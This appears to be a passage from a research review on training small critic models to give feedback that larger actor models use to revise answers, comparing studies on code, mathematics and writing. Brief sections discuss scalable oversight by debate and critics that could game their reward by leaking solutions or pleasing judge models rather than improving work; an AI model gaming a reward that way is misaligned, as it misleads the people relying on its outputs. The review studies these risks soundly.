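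In each round the actor writes eight answers to every training question, the weak critic comments on each, and the actor revises. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance and usefulness. Teacher and student then read the same original answer y, one token at a time, and each assigns probabilities to the next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the critiques that passed the filter:

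loss = average of Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ).

Here π is the actor, x the question, f the critique and y₍<t₎ the answer up to token t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. If the next word could be "therefore" or "unless", the student might assign them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the teacher, whose input includes a comment about an unchecked case, assigns 50% to each. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and training reduces it by raising the probability the student assigns to "unless".

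Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 to follow instructions using 2,500 examples and critiques from Phi-4-mini. Its average accuracy over eight attempts at each IFEval prompt rose from 61.60% to 68.74%, and its pass@8 rose from 75.97% to 80.41%. For science, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-4B's answers to 129 GPQA questions. On 121 held-out questions, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67%, and its pass@8 rose from 70.25% to 76.86%.

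These are the highest scores reached during training, and the average and pass@8 peaked at different times. On IFEval most of the improvement lasted, and the average was 68.69% at the end. On the science questions the average had fallen back to 39.26%, one point above where it started. Picking the best of ten rounds using the same questions that measure success makes a noisy result look like progress, so the IFEval result is more convincing.

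Jin and colleagues set out to help supervisors who cannot tell whether an answer is right, yet their filter checks every revised answer for correctness. A developer who can check answers could train the actor directly on the correct ones, or reward it for reaching them. The training results compare the actor only with an earlier version of itself, so they don't show whether the critiques add anything to what the answer key provides. The filter also doesn't require the first draft to be wrong, so if the actor starts with a right answer and keeps it, a relevant-looking critique can pass without having corrected anything.

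### Flaws that only a solver can see

The argument fails when finding the flaw requires the knowledge needed to solve the problem. For example, an actor might try to prove that a function f is continuous, which roughly means that its graph has no jumps. It constructs continuous functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, shows that fₙ(x) approaches f(x) at every x, and concludes that f is continuous. That conclusion doesn't follow. Each function xⁿ is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but their limit is 0 for every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1. The proof needs uniform convergence, which means that for any margin of error, all the functions from some point in the sequence onward stay within that margin of f at every x.

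In the triangle problem, the question stated the missed condition, but there is no such clue here. To object, the critic has to know about uniform convergence, and it would need the same knowledge to write the proof itself. Without that knowledge, it could still write "justify each step". That advice isn't misleading, but it applies to any proof, right or wrong. In the RIPPLE experiment, a generic critique was hardly better than none, and Kim and colleagues found the same for writing.

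Even a correct verdict may be too vague to help. *CriticGEC* (2026), a study of correcting Chinese grammar, reduced a trained critic's comments to saying only that the answer was correct or that the actor should try again. The actor then found slightly more errors but made many more unnecessary changes. The full comments raised the actor's score on one test set from 19.03 to 46.44, while comments from an untrained 8B critic lowered it. Feedback therefore has to be fairly specific to help, and in the continuity proof a critic can only be specific if it detects the flaw.

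Older experiments support Jin and colleagues' assumption that the actor can supply the knowledge, but count against the idea that the critic has the easier job. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could often repair its reasoning once it knew where the first mistake was. Finding the mistake, which is the critic's job, was harder, and GPT-4, the best of five models, located it correctly only 53% of the time. Knowing the solution may not be enough either, since *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate errors even when given a correct solution.

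Newer models are much better at this. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. The average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones was 76.6% for the 35B Qwen3.5 and 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models scored lower mainly because they accepted flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves without reporting the gap. In the continuity example, the critic might agree that a limit of continuous functions is continuous, or assume uniform convergence without saying so.

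Better instructions recovered much of the difference. Naik and colleagues found 12 prompts that together led a 120B model to identify all but three of 140 errors. One instructed the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. The prompts also made the model reject many correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set and decided each verdict by vote, which raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1 points. This result is encouraging for weak critics, but the "small" models had at least 20B parameters, far more than those Jin and colleagues used, and they judged proofs without guiding a revision.

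Criticising gets harder as the actor improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's solutions in *Variation in Verification* (2025). Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A weak critic paired with a much stronger actor therefore has fewer errors to find, but they are harder to see.

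Zhou and colleagues also found that models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections they examined involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar link between solving and judging. Gemini 3 Flash chose a repaired response over an unrepaired one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault unaided, compared with 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

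How closely the ability to criticise is tied to the ability to solve depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is far quicker than filling one in, with matrix multiplication, where checking the product is not much quicker than computing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for advanced mathematics, where three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. This is a low bar, because a model could match its rate of correct steps by approving every step.

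When the critic cannot detect a flaw, another model may be able to expose it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes having a weak supervisor judge a critique of the work, on the theory that this is easier than criticising the work directly. Another approach is debate, in which stronger models argue before a weaker judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved judgments about code and logic only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. For example, Opus 4.5 benefited from debates between copies of Opus 4.6, but it was only slightly weaker than the debaters.

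## The view that training a critic for its actor matters more than its size

Jin and colleagues did not train their critics to criticise. Other researchers think that useful criticism is a separate skill, which a small model can learn and a large one may lack. A model not trained as a critic has seen plenty of criticism in its training data, but it has had little feedback on which of its own comments an actor can use. These researchers provide that feedback by rewarding the critic according to the revisions its comments lead to.

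### How a critic learns from revisions

Training starts with a task and the actor's draft. The critic writes several critiques of the draft, which differ because a language model's output is partly random. The actor revises the draft separately under each critique, and a set of tests, an answer key or a judge scores the revisions. Each critique receives its revision's score as a reward. The training algorithm then updates the critic, but not the actor, to make high-scoring critiques more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

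Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Xie and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use, compares each critique with the others in its group. A critique with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The algorithm adjusts the critic to increase the average of Aᵢ log κ(cᵢ | x, y₀), where Aᵢ is the advantage of critique cᵢ and κ(cᵢ | x, y₀) is the probability that the critic writes it after reading task x and draft y₀. This makes critiques with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

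Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the San Francisco meeting plan, in which Ronald's meeting is too short and Nancy's starts too early. Each critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised plan breaks no constraints and 0 otherwise. If two of the four critiques earn a 1, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Critique | What the actor does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
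| Names both errors | Fixes both | 1 | +1 |
| Names only Ronald's short meeting | Fixes only that | 0 | −1 |
| "Check the times again" | Finds and fixes both errors itself | 1 | +1 |
| Calls the plan correct | Changes nothing | 0 | −1 |

All four critiques are of the same draft, so none of them scores well just because the task was easy. If the revisions had all succeeded or all failed, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from this draft.

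Two of the advantages in the table are due to luck, the vague critique's +1 and the −1 for the correct comment about Ronald. Over thousands of drafts, some of this luck averages out, because a critique that names both errors will lead to a correct plan more often than a vague one. The main studies differ mostly in how they handle the luck that remains.

### A critic trained on test results

In February 2025, Xie and colleagues applied the method to programming under the name CTRL. Their critic and actor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so neither had an advantage in size. They first fine-tuned the critic on critiques that the same model wrote when given each program's test results. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using groups of eight critiques and a reward of 1 whenever the revised program passed all its tests. The training set had 18,820 problems. In use, the critic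 is given the problem and the program but no test results.

The table shows results, averaged over five runs, for one round of critique and revision on CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems. The last two columns show recovery and disruption rates calculated from the published figures.

| Critic | Solved (%) | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | | |
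| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untrained | 8.36 | 2.5% | 23% |
| Same model, fine-tuned only | 8.36 | 3.8% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67 | 5.3% | 26% |
| Same 32B model after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 5.1% | 11% |

GPT-4o solves 20.61% of these problems alone, far more than the 32B model, yet it was the less useful critic. Over the five runs, GPT-4o's critiques repaired 40 programs and the trained critic's repaired 39, but of the 65 programs that were correct to begin with, GPT-4o's critiques broke 17 and the trained critic's broke 7. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the critic more helpful and less likely to break correct programs. The fine-tuned critic had learned to use the right format and to judge programs better, but it broke more correct programs than it had before any training.

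Further rounds widened the lead. After five, the actor solved 16.24% of problems with the trained critic and 12.48% with GPT-4o. The untrained 32B critic matched the trained one's first-round score of 11.76% only when it could see the test results.

Xie and colleagues then paired the trained critic with GPT-4o as the actor, a stronger model than the one it had trained with. GPT-4o's score on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round of revision and 25.45% after five. Revisions based on the critic's feedback broke 12% of GPT-4o's correct programs after one round and 15% after five. With the same critic before training, five rounds lowered the score to 19.52% and broke 31% of the correct programs.

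The gain did not carry over to every set of problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer programming problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 32.32% to 33.39% with the trained critic, but to 35.36% with the untrained one. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises, the trained critic made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. The experiments also had no control in which the model revised without a critique.

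The reward also had the side effect of making more programs time out. With the original 32B actor, 16.61% of programs on LiveCodeBench ran out of time after revision with the trained critic's critiques, compared with 10.54% of first drafts. One published critique suggests how this can happen. The task was to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s in which at least one of the two digits appears no more than k times. The draft added the number of stretches with few 0s to the number with few 1s, so it counted some stretches twice. The critic identified the overlap but recommended checking every possible stretch with nested loops, which is simpler to get right but much slower on long strings.

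### Rewarding the verdict as well as the revision

A critic has to decide whether the draft is right before it can give sensible advice. In October 2025, Xi and colleagues reported that rewarding a critic only for the revision does not teach it to judge the draft well. They trained 3B critics on school mathematics with three rewards. Two of the rewards, a correct final answer and the change in correctness from draft to revision, made the critic too cautious. It led the actor to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it also encouraged the actor to keep wrong answers. These two rewards differ only by a constant for critiques of the same draft, so it makes sense that they produced similar critics.

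The third reward gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for leaving a right one intact. It produced a critic that repaired more wrong answers but still put right ones at risk. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind. If the actor ignores a false verdict or recovers from it, the critic's reward does not fall.

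Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages and called the method Critique-RL. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the draft matches the answer key, whatever the actor does next. In the second, it maximises

correct revision + β₁ × correct verdict − β₂ × KL divergence from the stage-one critic,

where the first two terms are 1 or 0. The KL divergence, the same measure of difference that Jin and colleagues used for distillation, keeps the critic from drifting away from what it learned in the first stage. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each term. In place of GRPO they used a similar algorithm, RLOO, which compares each critique's reward with the average of the others.

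The ablations removed one part at a time and used Qwen2.5-3B as both critic and actor. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains 254 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Critic | MATH, final score (%) | MATH, correct verdicts (%) | AQuA, final score (%) | AQuA, correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | | 50.0 | |
| Fine-tuned only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Trained by CTRL's method | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
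| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Without stage one | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Without stage two | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Both stages, nothing to protect verdicts in stage two | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |

Every removal lowered the scores, but the separate first stage matters less than the argument for it implies. Skipping it lowered the MATH score by one point and led to seven fewer correct answers on AQuA. Rewarding verdicts at some point seems to matter more than rewarding them first, since even the critic trained without stage one judged MATH answers far more accurately than CTRL's. Compared with CTRL's method, the full training raised verdict accuracy on MATH by 13.5 points but the final score by only 2.5.

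Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier with 14B models. On the 2025 AIME, fine-tuning raised the critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's score rose only from 14.4% without a critic to 15.0% with one. A critic that rejected every answer would have been about 86% accurate, because the actor was wrong that often. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone then raised the actor's score to 18.5%, and adding a reward for correct revisions raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger 14B reasoning model as both actor and critic, the revision reward raised the score by 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME and lowered it by 0.7 points on the 2024 AIME.

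### Stronger actors and the alternative of training the actor

Xi and colleagues also gave their 7B critic to stronger actors. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 79.14% to 80.34% on 500 MATH problems, a gain of about six problems. On TheoremQA, which has university-level science questions the critic had not trained on, it rose from 21.38% to 23.50%. Critics trained by fine-tuning or by CTRL's method added less than 0.4 points on either test. This comparison favours the two-stage method, but its gains are small next to the 12.66 points the same critic added on MATH for an actor of its own size.

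A second actor, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is the same size as the critic but much better at mathematics because it has learned to reason at length. With the critic, its accuracy rose from 84.60% to 86.60% on the MATH problems and from 21.63% to 30.38% on TheoremQA. The critic's training probably contributed little to the TheoremQA gain. A critic that had only been fine-tuned raised the score there to 29.75%, although only 24% of its verdicts were correct, about the same as if it had approved every answer. The actor may have improved mainly because it had a second attempt, but the experiment didn't check this by having it revise without a critique.

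A developer who can train a critic could train the actor instead. Xi and colleagues compared the two choices using Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. Training the actor directly, with reinforcement learning on its own answers, brought it to 49.78%. Training it to correct itself, with an existing method called SCoRe, brought it to 56.52%. A fixed actor with a trained critic reached 58.40%. The critic triples the number of calls per answer, but extra calls did not close the gap for the directly trained actor, which scored 56.75% even when the most common of twelve answers was used.

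### Rewarding a critique only when the actor follows it

Neither verdict rewards nor test results solve the problem of the vague critique that got credit for the actor's own discovery. In writing there is also no answer key. Kim and colleagues address both difficulties in work from August 2026 with a reward they call TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge, the 120B model gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together. It rates four things:

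- whether the critique names a real and important weakness,
- whether the actor followed the critique,
- whether the revision improved the aspect that the critique was about,
- whether critique and revision stayed true to the original instruction.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the reward. It has instructions to score low if the text improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

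Such a judge might score the four critiques of the meeting plan by giving 9 to the one that names both errors, 6 to the one that names only Ronald's, 4 to "Check the times again" and 1 to the one that approves the plan. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.9, so the advantages are +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The advantage is now positive for the partial but correct critique and negative for the vague one.

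Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a critic for an actor that started as the same model. They compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards. One depended only on whether the revision was better than the draft, and the other only on how good the critique looked. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, rewarding a story critic for setting priorities and being specific and actionable, without using any revisions. Kim and colleagues also included gpt-oss-120B in their comparison as an untrained critic.

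The next table shows how much each critic raised the actor's score on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks on which the actor alone scored 72.33 out of 100. The first column is the gain from a single revision. The second is the gain when the actor wrote without a critic after training on its own successful revisions.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Gain after training the actor |
|---|---|---|
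| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | +1.49 | +3.08 |
| 8B, rewarded for how good the critique looks | +1.90 | +2.85 |
| 8B, rewarded for a better revision | +2.11 | +3.30 |
| 8B, rewarded by TAIScore | +2.78 | +3.63 |
| 8B, rewarded by TAIScore and retrained as the actor changed | | +4.39 |

Revising without any critique raised the score by 0.97, so the 120B critic's advice added about half a point and the best 8B critic's added nearly two. All three trained critics beat the 120B model on a single revision. After the actor's training, however, the best 8B critic led the 120B model by only 0.55 points, and the trained critic rewarded for good-looking critiques had fallen behind it. Filtering may explain part of this, because the actor trained only on revisions that a judge preferred to the draft, so most of a critic's bad advice was filtered out before the actor trained on it.

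The actor learned by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better text in a pair (here, the revision) relative to the worse one (the draft). In the last row of the table, critic and actor took turns training over three rounds. In each round, the critic trained on 2,000 tasks with the current actor, then the actor trained on 2,000 pairs made with the new critic's help. This brought the actor to 76.72. The reasoning behind alternating is that an improving actor makes different mistakes and can act on harder advice, so a critic trained for an earlier version becomes out of date.

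The result fits that reasoning, but it has another possible explanation. The one-stage version trained the actor on 6,000 pairs written by the original actor, while the alternating version used fresh pairs from the improved actor in every round. Fresh pairs often help preference training regardless of the critic. A run with fresh pairs and a fixed critic would show how much the critic's retraining added.

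### Better critiques that the actor could not carry out

Before turning to training, Kim and colleagues tested how size affects an untrained critic. They kept the task, draft and actor fixed and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one from the same family. One judge rated the critique without seeing the revision, and another rated how closely the revision followed the critique. The table shows how each measure changed, on a ten-point scale, with the larger critic.

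| Actor | Critics compared | Rating of the critique | How closely the actor followed it | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B and 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B and 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B and 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B and 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B and 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

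Larger critics wrote better-rated critiques for every actor, but the two smaller Qwen actors followed them less closely. Kim and colleagues conclude that a larger critic does not reliably give more useful feedback. However, the revision gain rose in all five comparisons, and the increases look less negligible on the 100-point scale used for the training results. On that scale, the larger critic added about 0.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. That is less than the gain from training an 8B critic but about as much as Qwen3-8B gained from revising without a critique. Using a larger model for the revision made a bigger difference, which is the main evidence for the view that the actor's ability sets the limit on revision quality.

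One example shows how a better critique can be harder to use. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic suggested separate additions: a former rival, a link between calligraphy and freedom, and an ending that showed the journey's effect on society. The 8B actor made most of these changes. The 32B critic proposed a redesign in which the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue all worked together. The actor borrowed a few symbols and made one conversation subtler, but it never connected the rival to the climax and left the dialogue preachy. The judge scored the 32B critic's advice higher than the 8B critic's (9.00 against 8.33), but scored the actor much lower on following it (3.50 against 8.75).

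Kim and colleagues call this a reachability gap, meaning the advice requires more than the actor can do. In another case, the actor lacked information. For a report on quantum computing, the 32B critic's advice called for recent studies by name, and the actor added references it had little basis for. An actor that could search might have followed the same advice well. The researchers picked these cases because they showed a higher-rated critique and a less faithful revision, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. The researchers also warn against treating the cases as evidence that smaller critics are generally better.

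### Whether a tailored critic suits other actors

If a critic learns what one actor can do, its advice should suit other actors less well. Kim and colleagues tested this by training three copies of an 8B critic, each with a different actor, and then using each copy to help train Qwen3-8B. The copy trained with Qwen3-8B raised that actor's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the copy trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. Between 63% and 76% of the benefit therefore carried over to a new actor.

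This result supports matching the critic to the actor, but it weakens the claim that training matters more than size. The untrained 120B critic raised the same actor's score by 3.08 points, more than either of the mismatched critics. On this evidence, a trained 8B critic outperforms the larger one only when paired with the actor it was trained for. This is a drawback for developers who change actors often, because they would need to train a critic on new scored revisions for each actor.

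Xie et al. and Xi et al. both found that their critics could help actors stronger than the ones the critics were trained with. Neither group trained a second critic for the stronger actor, so nobody knows how much better a matched critic would have done. The mismatch may also matter less for code and mathematics than for rewriting a story, because advice on code or mathematics, such as "this case is missing", suits many actors.

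### Separating training from size

The comparisons that seem to favour training most strongly vary both the critic's size or capability and its training. GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B were larger or more capable than the trained critics, but neither had been trained to critique the actor in question. They also came from different model families. None of these studies gave a large critic the same training, and such a critic might have easily beaten the small one. The studies therefore show that training can make up for a lack of size, but not that training matters more than size.

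Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, come closest to separating the effect of training from that of size. Their method, RCO, rewards a critique according to the share of the resulting revisions that a judge prefers to the draft. They trained critics of several sizes and tested them on conversation, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. The figures are the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the draft, with ties counting as half.

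| Critic | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 70.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 72.4 | |
| Llama 3, 8B | 75.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 82.2 | |

When the actors revised without a critique, the figure was 72.6, so the untrained Llama 2 critics added almost nothing at any size, while training the smallest one added about ten points. Size mattered much more in the Llama 3 family. Without training, the 70B critic did 6.4 points better than the 8B one, and training lifted the 8B critic only 2.1 points above the untrained 70B. Results for the two trained 70B critics, which are missing from the table, would settle the matter. The trained 7B and 13B critics differed by less than a point, which hints that size may matter less after training, but this is weak evidence because both models are small and one is only about twice the size of the other.

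Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues tested 7B, 14B and 32B models in every combination of actor and critic, with critics that could see test results. They concluded that a critic less capable than its actor usually makes the results worse, but their data hardly support this. Of the three pairs with a smaller critic, one did worse than the actor alone, one did the same, and one did 30% better. The scores were also very low. Every relative change is a multiple of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, which suggests that each actor alone solved only about ten problems, so one more or fewer would change the result by about 10%.

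Comparisons among critics of the same size avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues tested three rewards using the same 8B model and the same amount of training, and the results differed by up to 0.88 points on a single revision. Xi and colleagues' table likewise compares only 3B critics. These experiments show that the choice of reward matters, but they don't test how the same reward would affect a larger critic.

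### Judges that set the reward and the score

For code and mathematics, tests and answer keys determine whether a revision is right. For writing, Kim and colleagues use language models both to reward the critic and to score the final text. A critic could learn to give advice that leads to text these models score highly, such as text in a more elaborate style, without making the writing better for a human reader.

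They reply that the models that score the benchmarks are different from the one that supplies the reward. To check the reward itself, they had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 tasks. The two judges shared a top choice on 89.5% of tasks. When both judges preferred one revision in a pair over the other, they agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time. This rules out a quirk of a single judge, but many models could still share the same bias.

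The most persuasive reply is a blind test in which three students compared texts for 50 tasks. The majority preferred the actor trained with the 8B critic on 35 tasks and the one trained with the 120B critic on 7. They also preferred the actor from the alternating training to the one from a single stage by 36 tasks to 5. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but margins this wide are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they are more decisive than the judges' scores.

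Training a small critic may not require a large judge, at least where preferring one text to another is fairly easy. The 120B judge graded every critique the small critic learned from, so the critic's success might still depend on a large model. Yu and colleagues tested this possibility for their own method, which normally used a 72B judge. When the untrained 8B critic judged the revisions instead, the trained critic was about as good. Only the least accurate judge they tried produced a clearly worse critic.

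Yu and colleagues' human evaluation also gives a reason to judge critiques by the revisions they lead to. People preferred one baseline's critiques to those from two others, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. A judge that looks only at the critique can be misled in the same way.

### Critics that give away the answer

A critic rewarded for correct revisions gets the same reward whether it critiques the actor's answer or solves the problem itself and passes on the solution, as Opus may sometimes have done for Haiku on BrowseComp. Xie and colleagues tell their critic not to provide direct solutions, and Kim and colleagues tell theirs not to rewrite the text. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked leaking the solution from their fine-tuning data. None of the three groups' rewards includes a specific penalty for leaking solutions, so a critic that learned to leak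 them would still be rewarded.

Advice is also hard to distinguish from a solution. Another published CTRL critique concerns a problem that describes numbers in a circle and states whether each neighbouring pair is equal. The program must decide whether such numbers can exist. The critic advised grouping all positions linked by "equal" and then checking that no "not equal" pair falls within one group. It obeyed its instructions by writing no code, but it gave the actor a complete method that only had to be programmed.

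Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, to check 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It judged 96.2% of the verdicts correct and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high in quality, so most of the successes were probably not lucky guesses. The check does not show whether critiques leaked the answer, because a critique that works out the right answer and states it could also earn a high rating.

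The results with stronger actors are better evidence that the critics do more than supply solutions. Before training, the CTRL critic's base model solved 7.88% of the CodeContests problems, so it could seldom have supplied a solution that GPT-4o lacked. However, training may have improved its ability to solve them, and the two models may fail on different problems. Xie and colleagues do not report how many problems the trained critic could solve alone, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's gain could come from the critic's own solutions.

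## The view that the actor's ability to revise sets the limit

A critique can help only as much as the actor can use it. In Kim and colleagues' martial-arts story, the actor made poor use of the better-rated advice. Other researchers think such cases are typical, and that once a critic reaches a modest standard, the quality of the revision depends on the actor.

### Changing one role at a time

Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence. To measure the effects of drafting, criticising and revising separately, they started with the largest model in a family in all three roles, then replaced the model in one role with each smaller one in turn. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6B to 32B parameters and the Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B. When they tested Qwen3 critics of different sizes, for example, the 32B model wrote every draft and revision.

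The five benchmarks were:

- Meeting Planning, the task with Ronald and Nancy, which has all-or-nothing scoring.
- CNN/DailyMail, where the model summarises a news article and the score is the share of reference highlights that the summary covers.
- ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, where the score is the share of cells filled in correctly.
- PIE, where the model has to speed up a program without breaking it.
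- CollaboSentGen, where the model writes a missing sentence in a short story and GPT-4 rates how well it fits.

The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores as the model in each role changed. The units are percentage points, except for CollaboSentGen, which uses GPT-4's rating.

| Benchmark | Family | Drafting model varied | Critic varied | Refiner varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
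| Meeting Planning | Qwen3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Qwen3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| PIE | Qwen3 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | Qwen3 | 2.79 | 0.56 | 5.61 |
| | Gemma 3 | 2.46 | 0.63 | 4.36 |

In every row, changing the critic affected the score less than changing the drafting model or the refiner. With Qwen3 on PIE, changing the critic moved the score by at most 4 points, while changing the refiner moved it by up to 50. Yang and colleagues conclude that the refiner's size matters most, but their Gemma 3 results don't support this. On three of the five benchmarks, changing the drafting model moved the score more than changing the refiner did, and on PIE it moved the score more than twice as much.

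The critic's size also mattered more on some tasks than the conclusion suggests. On Meeting Planning with Qwen3, it made a difference of 9 points, more than half the 16-point difference made by the drafting model's size. This makes sense under all-or-nothing scoring, which favours a critic that finds every error.

Having a critic at all mattered more than the critic's size. Yang and colleagues compared revision with a 0.6B critic to revision without a critique, averaging over the sizes of the drafting model and refiner. The small critic added about 10 points on Meeting Planning and PIE, 8 on ZebraLogic and 5 on CNN/DailyMail. On the story task it raised GPT-4's rating by nearly 4, whereas the choice among six critics changed the rating by only 0.56. The small critic's gains are surprisingly large for its size, but readers can't check whether the control's instructions were equally clear,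 because the paper's appendix gives instructions only for revising with a critique.

### Refiners that spoil good drafts

Small refiners often lowered the draft's score, which they could have preserved by copying the draft unchanged. With Qwen3-32B in the other two roles, the revision scored below the first draft in 12 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and refiner size, and the 0.6B refiner lowered the score on all five benchmarks. The revision also scored below the draft in 9 of 30 combinations with 14B models in the other roles, 8 of 30 with 8B models, and 8 of 20 with Gemma 3.

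Yang and colleagues examined by hand 50 cases in which a 0.6B refiner had made a draft worse. In each, a 32B model had written both the draft and the critique. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the small refiner, while trying to follow it, also changed parts of the draft that were already right. In one logic puzzle, it received a correct critique and introduced new errors in cells that the critique had not mentioned, while a 32B refiner changed only what was necessary. In the other nine, the critique was misleading, and the small refiner followed it while the 32B refiner ignored it.

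The 9 cases make the large refiner look better than it is. Yang and colleagues picked only failures where the 32B refiner had done better with the same draft and critique, so the sample largely excludes cases where it also followed bad advice and made the answer worse. The figure of 41 could mislead too, because when most critiques are sound, most failures will follow sound critiques even if unsound ones are more dangerous. The 50 cases do show that a weak refiner can make a draft worse even when the critique is good.

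The prompts probably added to the damage. For logic puzzles, the critic is asked for feedback "to fix the errors", and for meeting plans, the refiner is told to correct the errors in the plan. Both prompts imply that the draft is wrong, which leaves little room to approve a good one. Models can treat this as an instruction to change something. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model that was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. If the critic could approve a draft and stop the revision there, a weak refiner would have far fewer chances to damage good drafts.

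### Critic size and critique quality

The size test would show that better critiques don't help the refiner only if the larger critics wrote much better critiques. Yang and colleagues had people rate 50 critiques from the 0.6B critic and 50 from the 32B critic on a five-point scale, where 3 or more means not misleading. On ZebraLogic, 64% of the small critic's critiques and 70% of the large critic's were rated 3 or higher. If each percentage comes from 50 critiques, the difference is three critiques. The larger critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors, which these ratings don't measure. The experiment therefore shows that the score depended little on critic size, but not how much it would depend on critique quality if the critiques differed more.

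Several features of the design may have made the critics perform similarly. Yang and colleagues capped every output at 700 tokens, which leaves a 32B model little space to work through a problem before commenting. They also limited Meeting Planning to five people and ZebraLogic to ten cells, because even their largest model struggled with harder cases. Errors in small puzzles are easier to find, so a more capable critic has less of an advantage. They ran only one round of revision, so a large critic could not correct a faulty first comment.

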